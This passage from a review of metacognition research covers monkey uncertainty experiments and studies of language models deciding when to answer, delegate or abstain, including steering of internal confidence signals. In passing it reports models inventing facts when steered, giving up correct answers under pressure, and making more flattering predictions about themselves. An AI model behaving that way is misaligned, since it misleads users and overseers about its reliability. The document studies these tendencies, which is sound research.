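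In a related experiment on gathering information, monkeys had to find food in one of several opaque tubes and could bend down to look through the tubes before choosing. They mostly looked when they hadn't seen where the food went and chose at once when they had. Hampton still suspects response competition here, because a monkey that knows where the food is may reach for it before doing anything else.

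### Association or an appraisal of risk?

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, tried to rule out associative learning by withholding immediate feedback. People and monkeys received a summary of their results only after each block of trials, so they couldn't link a particular stimulus to a particular reward or penalty. Both still declined the hardest trials.

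Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, answered with a simulation. A simple reinforcement-learning model, which learns by association, reproduced the main findings of that experiment and several others that researchers had said association could not explain. The simulation shows that a system can learn to avoid difficult trials without monitoring its own decisions, though it doesn't establish that monkeys learn this way. The worry is that AI agents trained by reinforcement may also learn to avoid difficult tasks without such monitoring.

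*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a recent review, reports a consensus that low-level association can't fully explain the primate results, although none of the standard experiments entirely rules out other explanations. The animals' choices carry over to new stimuli and from perception tasks to memory tasks. Hampton (2019) saw "solid grounds" for metacognition in at least some primates.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers is another well-known skeptic. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he accepts the case against associative explanations but argues that the monkeys are appraising risk. On his account, a monkey faced with two nearly identical patterns imagines pressing each key, expects to fail and sit through a dull time-out, and finds the third key more attractive. It is thinking about keys and rewards, not about its own mind. In the memory test, the monkey could follow the rule of taking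 the test only if a certain image was on the screen earlier, with a memory supplying the image. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, similarly explain looking through the tubes by a kind of curiosity about where the food is.

Carruthers and Williams cite two pieces of evidence. The first is from capuchin monkeys, which at first made no good use of the option to decline and so seemed to differ from cleverer species. But they had only two possible answers, so a guess succeeded half the time. When researchers gave the capuchins six, and the chance of guessing right fell below 20%, they began to decline sensibly. The second is from a study in which a team including Carruthers and Williams gave autistic and non-autistic adults a version of the monkeys' task and also asked them to rate their confidence. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated. The autistic participants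 were as good as the others at declining difficult trials but worse at rating their confidence.

One reply is that acting on uncertainty and reporting it are separate abilities, both metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams admit that their data don't exclude this, but they see little reason to believe it. Proust (2019) gives some reason to believe it, noting that animals succeed on nonverbal tests while three-year-old children fail to report reliably what they know.

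This dispute matters less for AI agents than it first appears. A monkey that declines because both answers seem likely to fail has an estimate of how likely it is to succeed, and that estimate causes its choice, so it would satisfy the first two of the five conditions. The shop's agent does much the same when it compares the expected losses from answering and abstaining. Carruthers denies that the monkey represents its uncertainty *as* a state of its own mind, but the accounts of precision don't require that. Le Pelley's explanation, unlike Carruthers's, would leave no role for confidence.

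### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal experiments for 17 language models (counting reasoning modes separately) released between early 2024 and August 2025. Each model first answered a set of questions normally, as a baseline. In the *Delegate Game*, it then read a record of how often a fictitious teammate had been right on 50 other questions. It could answer each new question itself or delegate it to the teammate, and its goal was to maximize the number the team got right.

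The best strategy for a model is to delegate a question whenever its teammate is more likely to get it right. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, and its teammate is right half the time. If the model delegates the harder half, the team will get 70% right, while either member alone would get 50%.

Ackerman used 447 difficult science questions and 500 obscure factual ones. Both sets came in a multiple-choice version and a short-answer version. The main danger was that models would delegate questions that merely looked difficult, so Ackerman controlled statistically for the following:

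- the field of a science question and how hard human raters had found it
- the topic of a factual question and the type of answer it needed, such as a number
- the length of the question and its share of characters that are not letters
- for models that revealed their token probabilities, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer

The last control is clever because a model may use signs of difficulty that no researcher has listed. If it can recognize when most people would fail a question, its guess should reflect many of those signs.

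Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together after removing what other measured factors can explain. Many of the models tended to answer the questions they had got right at baseline and delegate the ones they had got wrong. But the relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most about 0.3, and few models showed it on all four question sets. For a model that gets half its questions right and delegates half, a correlation of 0.3 would mean delegating 65% of the questions it would get wrong and 35% of those it would get right.

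Correctness is a poor measure of confidence, because a model can be unsure and guess right. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with the entropy of the model's baseline answers, which is how widely it spread its probability over the four options. The partial correlation between delegation and entropy reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer and more capable models generally did better on both measures. Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence predicted abstention when they controlled for features of the question, so results from two quite different designs indicate that question cues are not the full explanation.

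Ackerman dealt with response competition as Hampton had. In another version of the game, models had to say whether they would answer or delegate before they could answer. The effect shrank but generally remained in the models Ackerman tested. Competition between the answers and the option to delegate may therefore explain some of the original effect, but not all of it.

### How the models used question cues

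Together, the surface cues still often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own correctness or entropy did. However, nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more of the questions they answered *more* accurately. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those.

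This is the best behavioral evidence for the rival explanation. A model that delegated only on the basis of an accurate estimate of its own reliability would not hand over the questions it answers better. But the model may have had a habit of delegating questions about numbers, or it may have underestimated how well it could answer them. An experimenter could test this by showing the model its good results on such questions and seeing whether it becomes more willing to answer them.

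When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their stated confidence was more strongly related to surface signs of difficulty than their delegation decisions were, and usually less strongly related to entropy. In a simpler game with no teammate, where models could answer or pass, their choices also followed apparent difficulty more closely than delegation did. Having to compare itself with a particular teammate seems to make a model rely somewhat less on which questions are usually considered hard.

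Fixed tendencies also had a large effect. Nearly all the models used the teammate's record, delegating more when the teammate was better, but some hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were almost always biased toward answering, GPT-5 most of all. Grok 3 was biased toward delegating. On one question it had given its baseline answer a probability of 74%, but it still delegated to a teammate who had been right on five questions out of 50, explaining that the teammate might have some special knowledge.

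Claude Opus 4.1 also sometimes gave reasons, but they were too inconsistent to show what drove its decisions. The record didn't include the model's own results, but Opus put its score at 11 out of 50 in one explanation and 32 out of 50 in another. In a third, it said it had no confident knowledge of the subject and then chose to answer.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team was more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its better member. A weak signal doesn't fully explain this, because the hypothetical model with a correlation of 0.3 would raise its team from 50% to 57.5% if the teammate were right half the time. That gain depends on the model delegating at a sensible rate and keeping its baseline answers, but Ackerman's models changed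 their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. A model can have some information about its own reliability and still lose the benefit because it uses a bad threshold for delegating or its answers are unstable.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. In the *Second Chance Game*, the model sees a question from the baseline test and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. It doesn't see that answer, but it has to give a different one. A person in this position could notice which answer comes to mind, assume they had given it before, and choose another.

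Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version of the game in which the earlier answer had been lost in transmission. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 0.375, because it has gained 30 of a possible 80 percentage points. Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have.

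A model could change its answers more often without anticipating them. It might pick at random, pick something implausible, or somehow make its choices noisier. Random choice doesn't fit the results, because nearly all the models did better than chance on the questions they had originally got wrong. Implausible choices don't fit most of the models either, since they usually switched to their second choice. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman's interim report, found that GPT-4o did this in 73% of its changes on the factual questions and 44% on the science questions, compared with 33% expected by chance.

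Noise is harder to exclude, because Grok 3 and Qwen 3 spread their probability more widely in the game than at baseline, as added noise would make them do. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on both sets of questions, changed their answers more often in a way that none of the three alternatives could explain. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini were not among the best performers in the Delegate Game, and Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer and judging one's confidence in it are separate skills.

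Even these successes look less like self-prediction because the models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. A person should find it easiest to avoid their earlier answer when they are sure what it was. A simple bias against the leading option would produce the models' pattern, because nearly tied answers would change most easily. A model could also succeed by avoiding the option that any model with similar training would be most likely to choose, which requires no information specific to itself.

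The game adds little evidence that models act on confidence, but it does suggest that some models use their own likely answer to control what they say next. Cues such as length and topic can't explain this alone, since they don't indicate which of four options to avoid.

### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

Behavior gives only indirect evidence of the cues inside a model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have found one such cue directly. They look for *features*, patterns in a model's activity that respond to something recognizable, such as a language or a type of error, by training a second network to break the activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once.

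Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of athletes, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names into known and unknown by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some features were active for known names and others for unknown names, across all four categories. Adding the "unknown" feature to a chat model's activity made it refuse questions about known names, and adding the "known" feature made it invent facts about unknown ones.

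The researchers had found these features in the pretrained model, before anyone trained it to decline, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal. The learned habit may therefore consist in using that internal signal, which makes the two look less like competing explanations.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activate the features for known answers, it answers that Batkin plays chess.

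The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. They propose that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't identify his papers. People in the arithmetic experiment made a similar mistake when familiar numbers led them to try to recall an answer they had never learned.

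Familiarity with a name is a private cue in Hampton's sense, because it depends on what the particular model learned and not on how the name looks. It varies with how likely the model is to be right, and changing it changes what the model does, so it roughly meets the first two conditions. It is also a heuristic, because it depends on the name when it should depend on the question. An agent that relied on it alone would be as confident about a famous person's shoe size as about their birthplace.

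Confidence that depends on the particular fact would need a signal from the attempt to recall it. In *SCIURus*, Teplica and colleagues (2025) disabled and restored parts of eight models as the models answered mostly factual questions. They found strong evidence that a model's uncertainty arises in the same parts of the network that determine whether its answers are factual. This gives some support to the idea that confidence uses such a signal, since we would expect uncertainty to arise there if it depended on how well recall was going.

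### The same question with different knowledge

A question's length, topic and wording are the same for every model. If two models each abstain on questions that only the other can answer, those cues can't explain why they abstain on different questions. Hampton's trials without an image are the animal version of this test, because the monkey faced the same choice as usual and only its memory was different.

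A clean version for AI agents would use two copies of one model. Researchers could invent two brands of dishwasher and teach each copy the warranty terms of a different brand. Each copy should then answer questions about the brand it has studied and delegate the rest. Familiarity with the name could still explain this behavior, since each copy would have seen one name more often. To test for this, the researchers could also teach each copy something irrelevant about the other brand, such as the color of its logo. A copy that then gave warranty dates for that brand would be relying on familiarity with the name.

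The evidence so far comes less close to isolating the model's knowledge. Ackerman uses statistical controls instead, which can remove only the effects of cues that somebody has measured. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* changes the models themselves by using smaller versions, damaging part of their memory, cutting their reasoning short, storing their numbers less precisely or giving them evidence to work from. Its main finding is that the reliability of a model's confidence depends on the source of the model's competence as well as its accuracy.

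This finding is compatible with both explanations. If confidence came entirely from question cues, it would stay the same when a model lost the relevant memory, and so become less reliable. If it came from the attempt to recall, it should fall along with accuracy. Comparing confidence in each question before and after the memory loss is more useful here than an overall reliability score for each condition. Training a model to predict its own accuracy, as *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes, doesn't separate the explanations by itself, because question cues may be enough to make good predictions.

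### Transfer to new tasks

A general estimate of reliability should help with every task that depends on it, whereas a habit of giving one response to one kind of prompt should be of little use when the response changes. Psychologists therefore took it seriously when monkeys carried their choices over from perception tasks to memory tasks.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this reasoning to two tasks. In one, a model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it was given two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. If the model uses the same internal confidence for both, training on either task should improve the other, but it did not in either direction. The training improved performance on the trained task, perhaps by changing how the model put confidence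 into words, without improving a signal that both tasks shared.

Other training has transferred better. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used one prompt to test whether a model knew an answer and another to ask the model whether it knew. They then trained the model so that its reports matched its knowledge, and the improvement carried over to a range of settings not used in training.

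*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, is the closest test of the link between delegation and stated confidence. It compared the model's stated confidence with how widely the model spread its probability across possible answers when it answered the same question separately. The two already agreed better than chance after pretraining, and post-training improved the match. The researchers then trained the model on the Delegate Game, using examples labeled only "answer" or "delegate". This also improved its stated confidence, although the labels contained no confidence ratings for it to copy.

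A habit of producing the word "delegate" would not have this effect, but a habit of responding to cues in the questions might, if both tasks used similar questions. The model could have learned in training that certain topics are difficult for it, then lowered its stated confidence on those topics. The researchers instead favor the explanation that training connects an existing signal of uncertainty to more kinds of output. As evidence, they found that the model's activity during confidence reports contained more information about its separate answers after training, and that altering this activity changed its reports while mostly preserving its accuracy. They claim only a limited form of metacognition, which seems right.

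The failed transfer between rating one question and comparing two does not really contradict this, because the models and training methods differed, and comparing two questions takes more than reading a signal for each. But the failure is evidence against the idea that models have a single estimate they can use for any task.

### Intervention on the signal

Steering changes a model's internal activity but not the question, so cues in the question can't explain the results. As with Gemma, it is hard to know what the steering vector represents. One way to find out is to extract the vector from one task and apply it in another.

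*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, also from 2026, does this with a larger model. The researchers found directions in the model's activity that matched its uncertainty while it answered multiple-choice factual questions. These directions were also informative about its uncertainty on other sets of questions, and when it was stating its confidence or deciding whether to delegate. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. As with Gemma 4, the directions came from ordinary question answering, so they are less likely to represent just an inclination to delegate.

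Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The researchers conclude that the directions are enough to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. Something else can drive the decision when they are gone, possibly another signal of uncertainty or the question cues that Ackerman found so influential.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the test from abstaining and delegating to *backtracking*, in which a reasoning model drops an answer it has proposed and thinks again. The researchers took a direction from the model's internal activity when it stated high or low confidence. Steering along this direction changed how likely the model was to backtrack, how many more answers it proposed and how long it reasoned. Steering at a single token also had more reliable effects than rewording the proposed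 answer to sound more confident, so the model's behavior depended more consistently on its internal state than on how confident the wording was.

The vector for stated confidence could also steer whether the model backtracked or settled on an answer, but a vector that separated those two behaviors could steer only that choice, not stated confidence. This bears on the Gemma 4 result, where the signal might have been only a readiness to commit. If stated confidence and readiness to commit were the same thing inside these reasoning models, either vector should have steered both. The direction for stated confidence seems to contain something more general, which influences whether the model commits.

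Stated confidence can be easy to steer without causing any other behavior. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering raised and lowered stated confidence almost in proportion to the strength of the vector, on both mathematics and factual questions. But the models in that test only rated their confidence and did not solve the problems, so the result doesn't show whether steering would also change their decisions.

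Steering is also limited as evidence in all of these studies, because pushing a model's activity along a direction can change its behavior even if the model makes little use of that direction without steering. This caveat also appears in the backtracking study, and the weak effect of removing the directions in Llama-3.3-70B suggests that it matters. A stronger test would use questions on which the cues and the model's knowledge disagree, such as the numerical questions that several models delegated despite answering them well. Removing the uncertainty signal should disrupt the model's choices on those questions if confidence normally drives delegation, but the model should keep delegating them if the cues drive it.

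## Whether the confidence is about the agent itself

The steering experiments suggest that a signal of uncertainty can influence whether a model abstains or delegates, but they don't show what the model is uncertain about. A forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance is uncertain about the weather, and the forecast need not be about the forecaster. The third condition requires an estimate of the agent's own knowledge, abilities or plans.

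### Four objects of confidence

Suppose the shop's AI agent learned from an old product page that a certain dishwasher has a three-year warranty, and the manufacturer has since shortened it to two. However often customers ask, the agent gives the same wrong date. How confident it is depends on what the confidence is about:

| Object of confidence | How confident the agent is | Why |
|---|---|---|
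| This answer is true | Very | It gives nearly all its token probability to one date |
| I know this kind of thing | Not very, if it has learned of its past mistakes | It has often been wrong about warranties |
| My plan will work | Very, if the plan is to check the order records | The records are right even though its memory is wrong |
| I am ready to commit to this answer | It depends on the instructions | The shop may demand an answer to every question, or send all warranty questions to the service department |

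When an agent answers a question about a dishwasher, its confidence in the answer is a belief about the dishwasher. That confidence differs from one agent to another, but it is still about the dishwasher, just as two thermometers with different readings both measure the temperature of the same room. Readiness to commit to an answer is a state of the agent, but it need not be an estimate of anything, since someone can be ready to jump without having judged whether they will land safely.

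Only an agent's confidence in its own knowledge or plan counts as confidence about itself. Confidence in a plan can still fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, as it did for the player whose offer disappeared.

Outdated knowledge seems to make language models overconfident. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that a partial or outdated memory of the facts causes much more overconfidence than complete ignorance does.

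### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists have worked out what a system needs to judge its own decisions rather than the world. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several models of a person who sees something moving left or right, presses a key to show which, and says how confident they are.

In a *first-order* model, a single internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence. Suppose the signal averages +1 when the movement is to the right and −1 when it is to the left, with a standard deviation of 1, and both directions are equally common. If the signal on one trial is x, then:

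$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

A signal of 0.5 makes the person choose right with a confidence of 0.73, and a signal of −0.5 makes them choose left with the same confidence. Their confidence never falls below 0.5, because a signal favoring the other direction would have made them choose that direction. A first-order system can therefore be unsure, but it can't conclude that it has just made a mistake.

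People often notice their mistakes, sometimes almost as they press the key. One explanation is that evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If a signal of 0.5 made the person choose right and a second signal is −1.5, the combined chance that right was correct is only 12%. Fleming and Daw call this a *postdecisional* model. It allows people to detect errors, but their confidence is still based on evidence about the movement.

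In a *second-order* model, the choice and the confidence depend on different signals, which may be correlated. The person has to work out how far to trust their own choice, given what they now believe about the movement. Suppose they choose correctly 84% of the time, and the two signals are independent. They choose left, but the signal behind their confidence favors right by three to one, which on its own would give left a 25% chance of being correct. But their choice is also evidence, and their 84% accuracy gives odds of 5.25 to 1 in favor of left. The combined odds are 1.75 to 1, so their confidence should be 64%. If the second signal favored right by ten to one, their confidence would be 34%, and they would conclude that they had probably made a mistake.

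This leads to the odd prediction that making a choice should help people judge their own accuracy. Confidence ratings made after choosing should distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than ratings made before, and should be lower overall. Fleming and Daw found some support in another team's experiment with anagrams. The ratings of people who decided first did distinguish better, although the drop in overall confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments, in which accuracy judgments improved both times but overall confidence dropped only once.

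A second-order estimate satisfies the third condition more clearly than a first-order one, because it uses a figure for how reliable the agent's own choices are. But Fleming and Daw point out that the same calculation could be used to judge somebody else's choices, so it doesn't require any special view of oneself.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. A model is a first-order system if it always gives its most probable answer and its confidence is the probability of that answer. Even when that probability is low, no other answer has a higher one, so the confidence never indicates that another answer would have been better. To detect an error, the model needs a partly separate evaluation of its answer. Verbal confidence could come from such an evaluation, since researchers often collect it by showing the model its own answer and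 asking how likely it is to be right.

### Verbal confidence and the decision to commit

In the experiments described earlier, Kumaran had each model answer a question, rate its confidence, and later decide whether to stand by the answer. This setup can test what the confidence is about. Kumaran calculated two discrimination scores for each measure of confidence, one for predicting the later decision and one for predicting whether the answer was correct. The first score minus the second is what Kumaran calls the *decision–truth gap*.

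| | Verbal confidence | Token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap, models that do not reason first | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Median gap, reasoning models | +0.16 | −0.03 |

Verbal confidence predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, and in models that do not reason first, they predicted correctness better than verbal confidence did. The comparison is less clear for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning and the probability of the final answer reflects little of it.

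The gap alone proves very little. If a model abstains whenever its verbal confidence is below 60%, then verbal confidence predicts abstention perfectly, even if it is a poor predictor of whether the model's answers are correct. Kumaran therefore removed from verbal confidence everything that the token probabilities could account for. If verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict nothing. In the models that do not reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for correctness was 0.49. When verbal confidence was instead removed from the token probabilities, what was left scored 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

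The earlier finding that Gemma 4's activity predicted its later decision much better than it predicted correctness fits this pattern. The direction that best predicted the decision was also nearly perpendicular to the one that best predicted correctness, so the model's activity could change along one while barely changing along the other. The score for predicting the decision was 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had answered, and 0.94 just after it answered. The wording of the question was available at both points, so the later signal can't be just a response to that wording.

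The steering results, in which each kind of confidence had its own influence on abstention, come only from Gemma 4. In Gemma 3, the vectors for verbal and token-probability confidence were too similar to separate.

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly expresses a readiness to commit, but a bad estimate of reliability could produce the same results. Suppose a model judges how likely its answers are to be right by how fluent they are, and fluency has little to do with truth. If its confidence ratings and its decisions both follow this judgment, the ratings will predict the decisions but not whether the answers are correct. The ratings would still be estimates of correctness, and Kumaran accepts that confidence doesn't have to be accurate to count as confidence.

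Raising the penalty for mistakes could separate the two explanations, because it should make a model less ready to commit without changing its estimate of its own accuracy. Wang and colleagues did raise the penalty, but neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much, so their results don't help to separate the explanations.

GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the factual questions when Kumaran included a warning to be cautious in the prompt, and on 35% without it. Its original answers and confidence ratings were the same in both cases, so the state it was in after answering can't alone have determined whether it abstained. If that state was a readiness to commit to an answer, the instructions could still override it.

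### Is readiness to commit a form of policy precision?

Readiness to commit is somewhat like policy precision, the agent's confidence in its own evaluation of what to do. Both concern action, and neither has to match the agent's accuracy. For example, Deane's creature can be overconfident about its own control. If the signal in Gemma were a form of policy precision, it would be closer to what the active inference accounts describe than an accurate estimate of correctness would be.

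The main difficulty is that policy precision multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it never changes which policy scores best. Gemma 4 always gave its most probable reply in Kumaran's tests, so a change in precision at that final choice would not have changed any of its decisions. Steering did change some of them, so it must have altered the score of committing relative to abstaining. In active inference, that comparison depends on expected free energy.

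Low precision also makes an agent's choices more random without favoring caution, whereas low readiness to commit pushes only toward abstaining.

Precision may still act earlier in the network. The model might first estimate how far to trust its plans, then hold back when that estimate is low. But there is little evidence that the signal in Gemma builds up over many trials, as the estimate in Hesp and colleagues' rat does. Gemma's signal appears after a single answer. If it were a general estimate of how well the model's plans work, a run of failures on one task should lower it on the next.

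Readiness to commit therefore seems closer to a preference for one policy over another than to policy precision or knowledge of one's accuracy. If so, the agent may have evaluated its options without estimating how good its evaluations are.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers could also try to train a model to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models this way on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering a question, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option. The researchers tested the models on topics not in their training sets.

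Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the researchers read confidence from the models' internal activity instead, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.73. Some of the increase may come from this change in measurement.

The trained confidence did not always follow accuracy, however. On unfamiliar material it followed *output consistency*, which is how strongly the model favors one option, whether or not that option is right:

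$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, and M is the number of options. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy, which the researchers define as the probability it gives to the right option, is 0.97 if its preferred option is right and 0.01 if another is. The shop's agent with the outdated warranty is in the second situation.

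On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions were much like the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence went back to following consistency. In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

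Yax and colleagues liken consistency to first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They liken learned accuracy to third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn the same thing from the model's record. The first-person signal works on new topics but misses false beliefs that the model holds firmly. The third-person signal can detect these beliefs, but only on topics close to those the model has trained on.

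Learned accuracy fits "I know this kind of thing" well, and so fits the third condition. Consistency is harder to classify. The concentration of the agent's beliefs is a fact about the agent, but it is first-order in Fleming and Daw's terms and contains no information about how often such beliefs turn out to be true.

These models also could not act on their confidence, because after training they only predicted their accuracy and could no longer answer questions.

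### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own minds, meaning a way of knowing their mental states that nobody else has. For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching what you do. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) define the term strictly for language models in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. A model has privileged access to something if it can work it out from information in its internal states, but an observer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can't reliably do so.

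An agent could meet the third condition without privileged access, for instance by keeping a record of its mistakes. But the tests are still useful, because if a second model predicts an agent's accuracy as well as the agent does, the agent may be relying only on a general sense of which questions are hard for language models.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behavior, such as whether it would continue a series with an even number, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behavior from the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. When the researchers changed a model's behavior with further training, its predictions also shifted toward the new behavior. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on harder tasks,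 such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

Later results are mixed:

- *[Explaining internal computations.]* *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models learned to explain their own workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable.
- *[Explaining answers.]* *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behavior than an explanation from a different family of models that had given the same answer.
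- *[Predicting the effect of a changed prompt.]* In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict each other as well as they predicted themselves.
- *[Judging grammar.]* *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

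A model can also describe itself correctly by reading its own output. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to write a sentence and then judge their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. According to Aoki and colleagues, models generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model could judge the temperature from the same text just as well.

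*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 model versions, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on behavior such as giving up a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions of their own behavior had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. A model's behavior correlated about as well with its predictions for "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and better with other models' predictions about *themselves* (0.35). The frontier models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that its predictions became more flattering.

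These results are most damaging where models differ from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that on some tests of how agents follow a company's policies, nearly all the reliable variation in behavior was specific to the model, so there was a lot for a model to know about itself in particular. On a test of which academic subjects a model finds hard, only about 4% of the reliable variation was model-specific, so a model could judge its own accuracy in those subjects well just by knowing what language models generally find hard.

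### Knowing whether one's own answer is right

Predictions about one's own correctness are the most relevant to abstention. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from a question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama was right about itself 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama 78.2% of the time. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would score about the same. But Xiao and colleagues also found, with other models and without training, that models predicted their own correctness no better than other models did.

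When the predicting model could also see the answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being able to answer more of the questions correctly. If so, Llama could still have some information about its own answers that Qwen lacks.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for this private sense by training simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's activity on the same question. Over all the questions, using the model's own activity did not consistently give better predictions. But the two models were both right or both wrong about 75% to 80% of the time, so a signal that predicted one model's success would usually predict the other's too.

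The researchers therefore tested the classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions in all three main models, but still had none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers of the network, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact.

This is good evidence that a model's activity contains information about its own factual knowledge, beyond how hard the question is for models in general. It isn't evidence that the model uses this information, because the classifiers were separate programs that could succeed even if the information had no effect on the model's decisions. Ackerman's Second Chance Game did test behavior, but a model could succeed at it without any information specific to itself.

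A signal can also appear to be about the agent because of how researchers obtained it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found a direction for what they call "self-assessed capability" by comparing the model's activity when a prompt described it as a mathematical expert with its activity when the prompt described it as a small model that often makes mistakes. Steering a 14-billion-parameter model along this direction raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%, so the direction affects performance, but it represents what the prompt said about the model. Researchers could show that it represents the model's own assessment only if it varied with the model's real ability when the prompt stayed the same.

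### The HOT-3 test

*Higher-order theories* hold that consciousness depends on a system monitoring its own mental states. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues drew on these and other scientific theories of consciousness to list indicators that researchers could look for in AI. One of these, HOT-3, requires an agent that acts on beliefs formed by a general system and tends to update those beliefs in response to monitoring of its own thinking.

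Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B for this indicator. One of their tasks set a fact the model knew against a false claim in the prompt. A prompt might attribute to *Encyclopedia Britannica* the claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, for instance, and ask who made it. (The correct answer is Nissan.)

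While the model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal activity into a separate run of the same model and checked whether the resulting text named Fiat or Nissan. They call the frequency of each name its *belief dominance*. In Gemma, the typical difference in belief dominance was 0.45 in favor of the true answer when the prompt made no false claim. It was 0.22 in favor of the false answer when the false claim came from an anonymous Reddit post, and 0.40 when it came from an encyclopedia.

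The researchers then amplified whichever answer the model had not chosen. Across both models and two tasks, this shifted probability toward that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any such shift as a success, even if the model's answer stayed the same.

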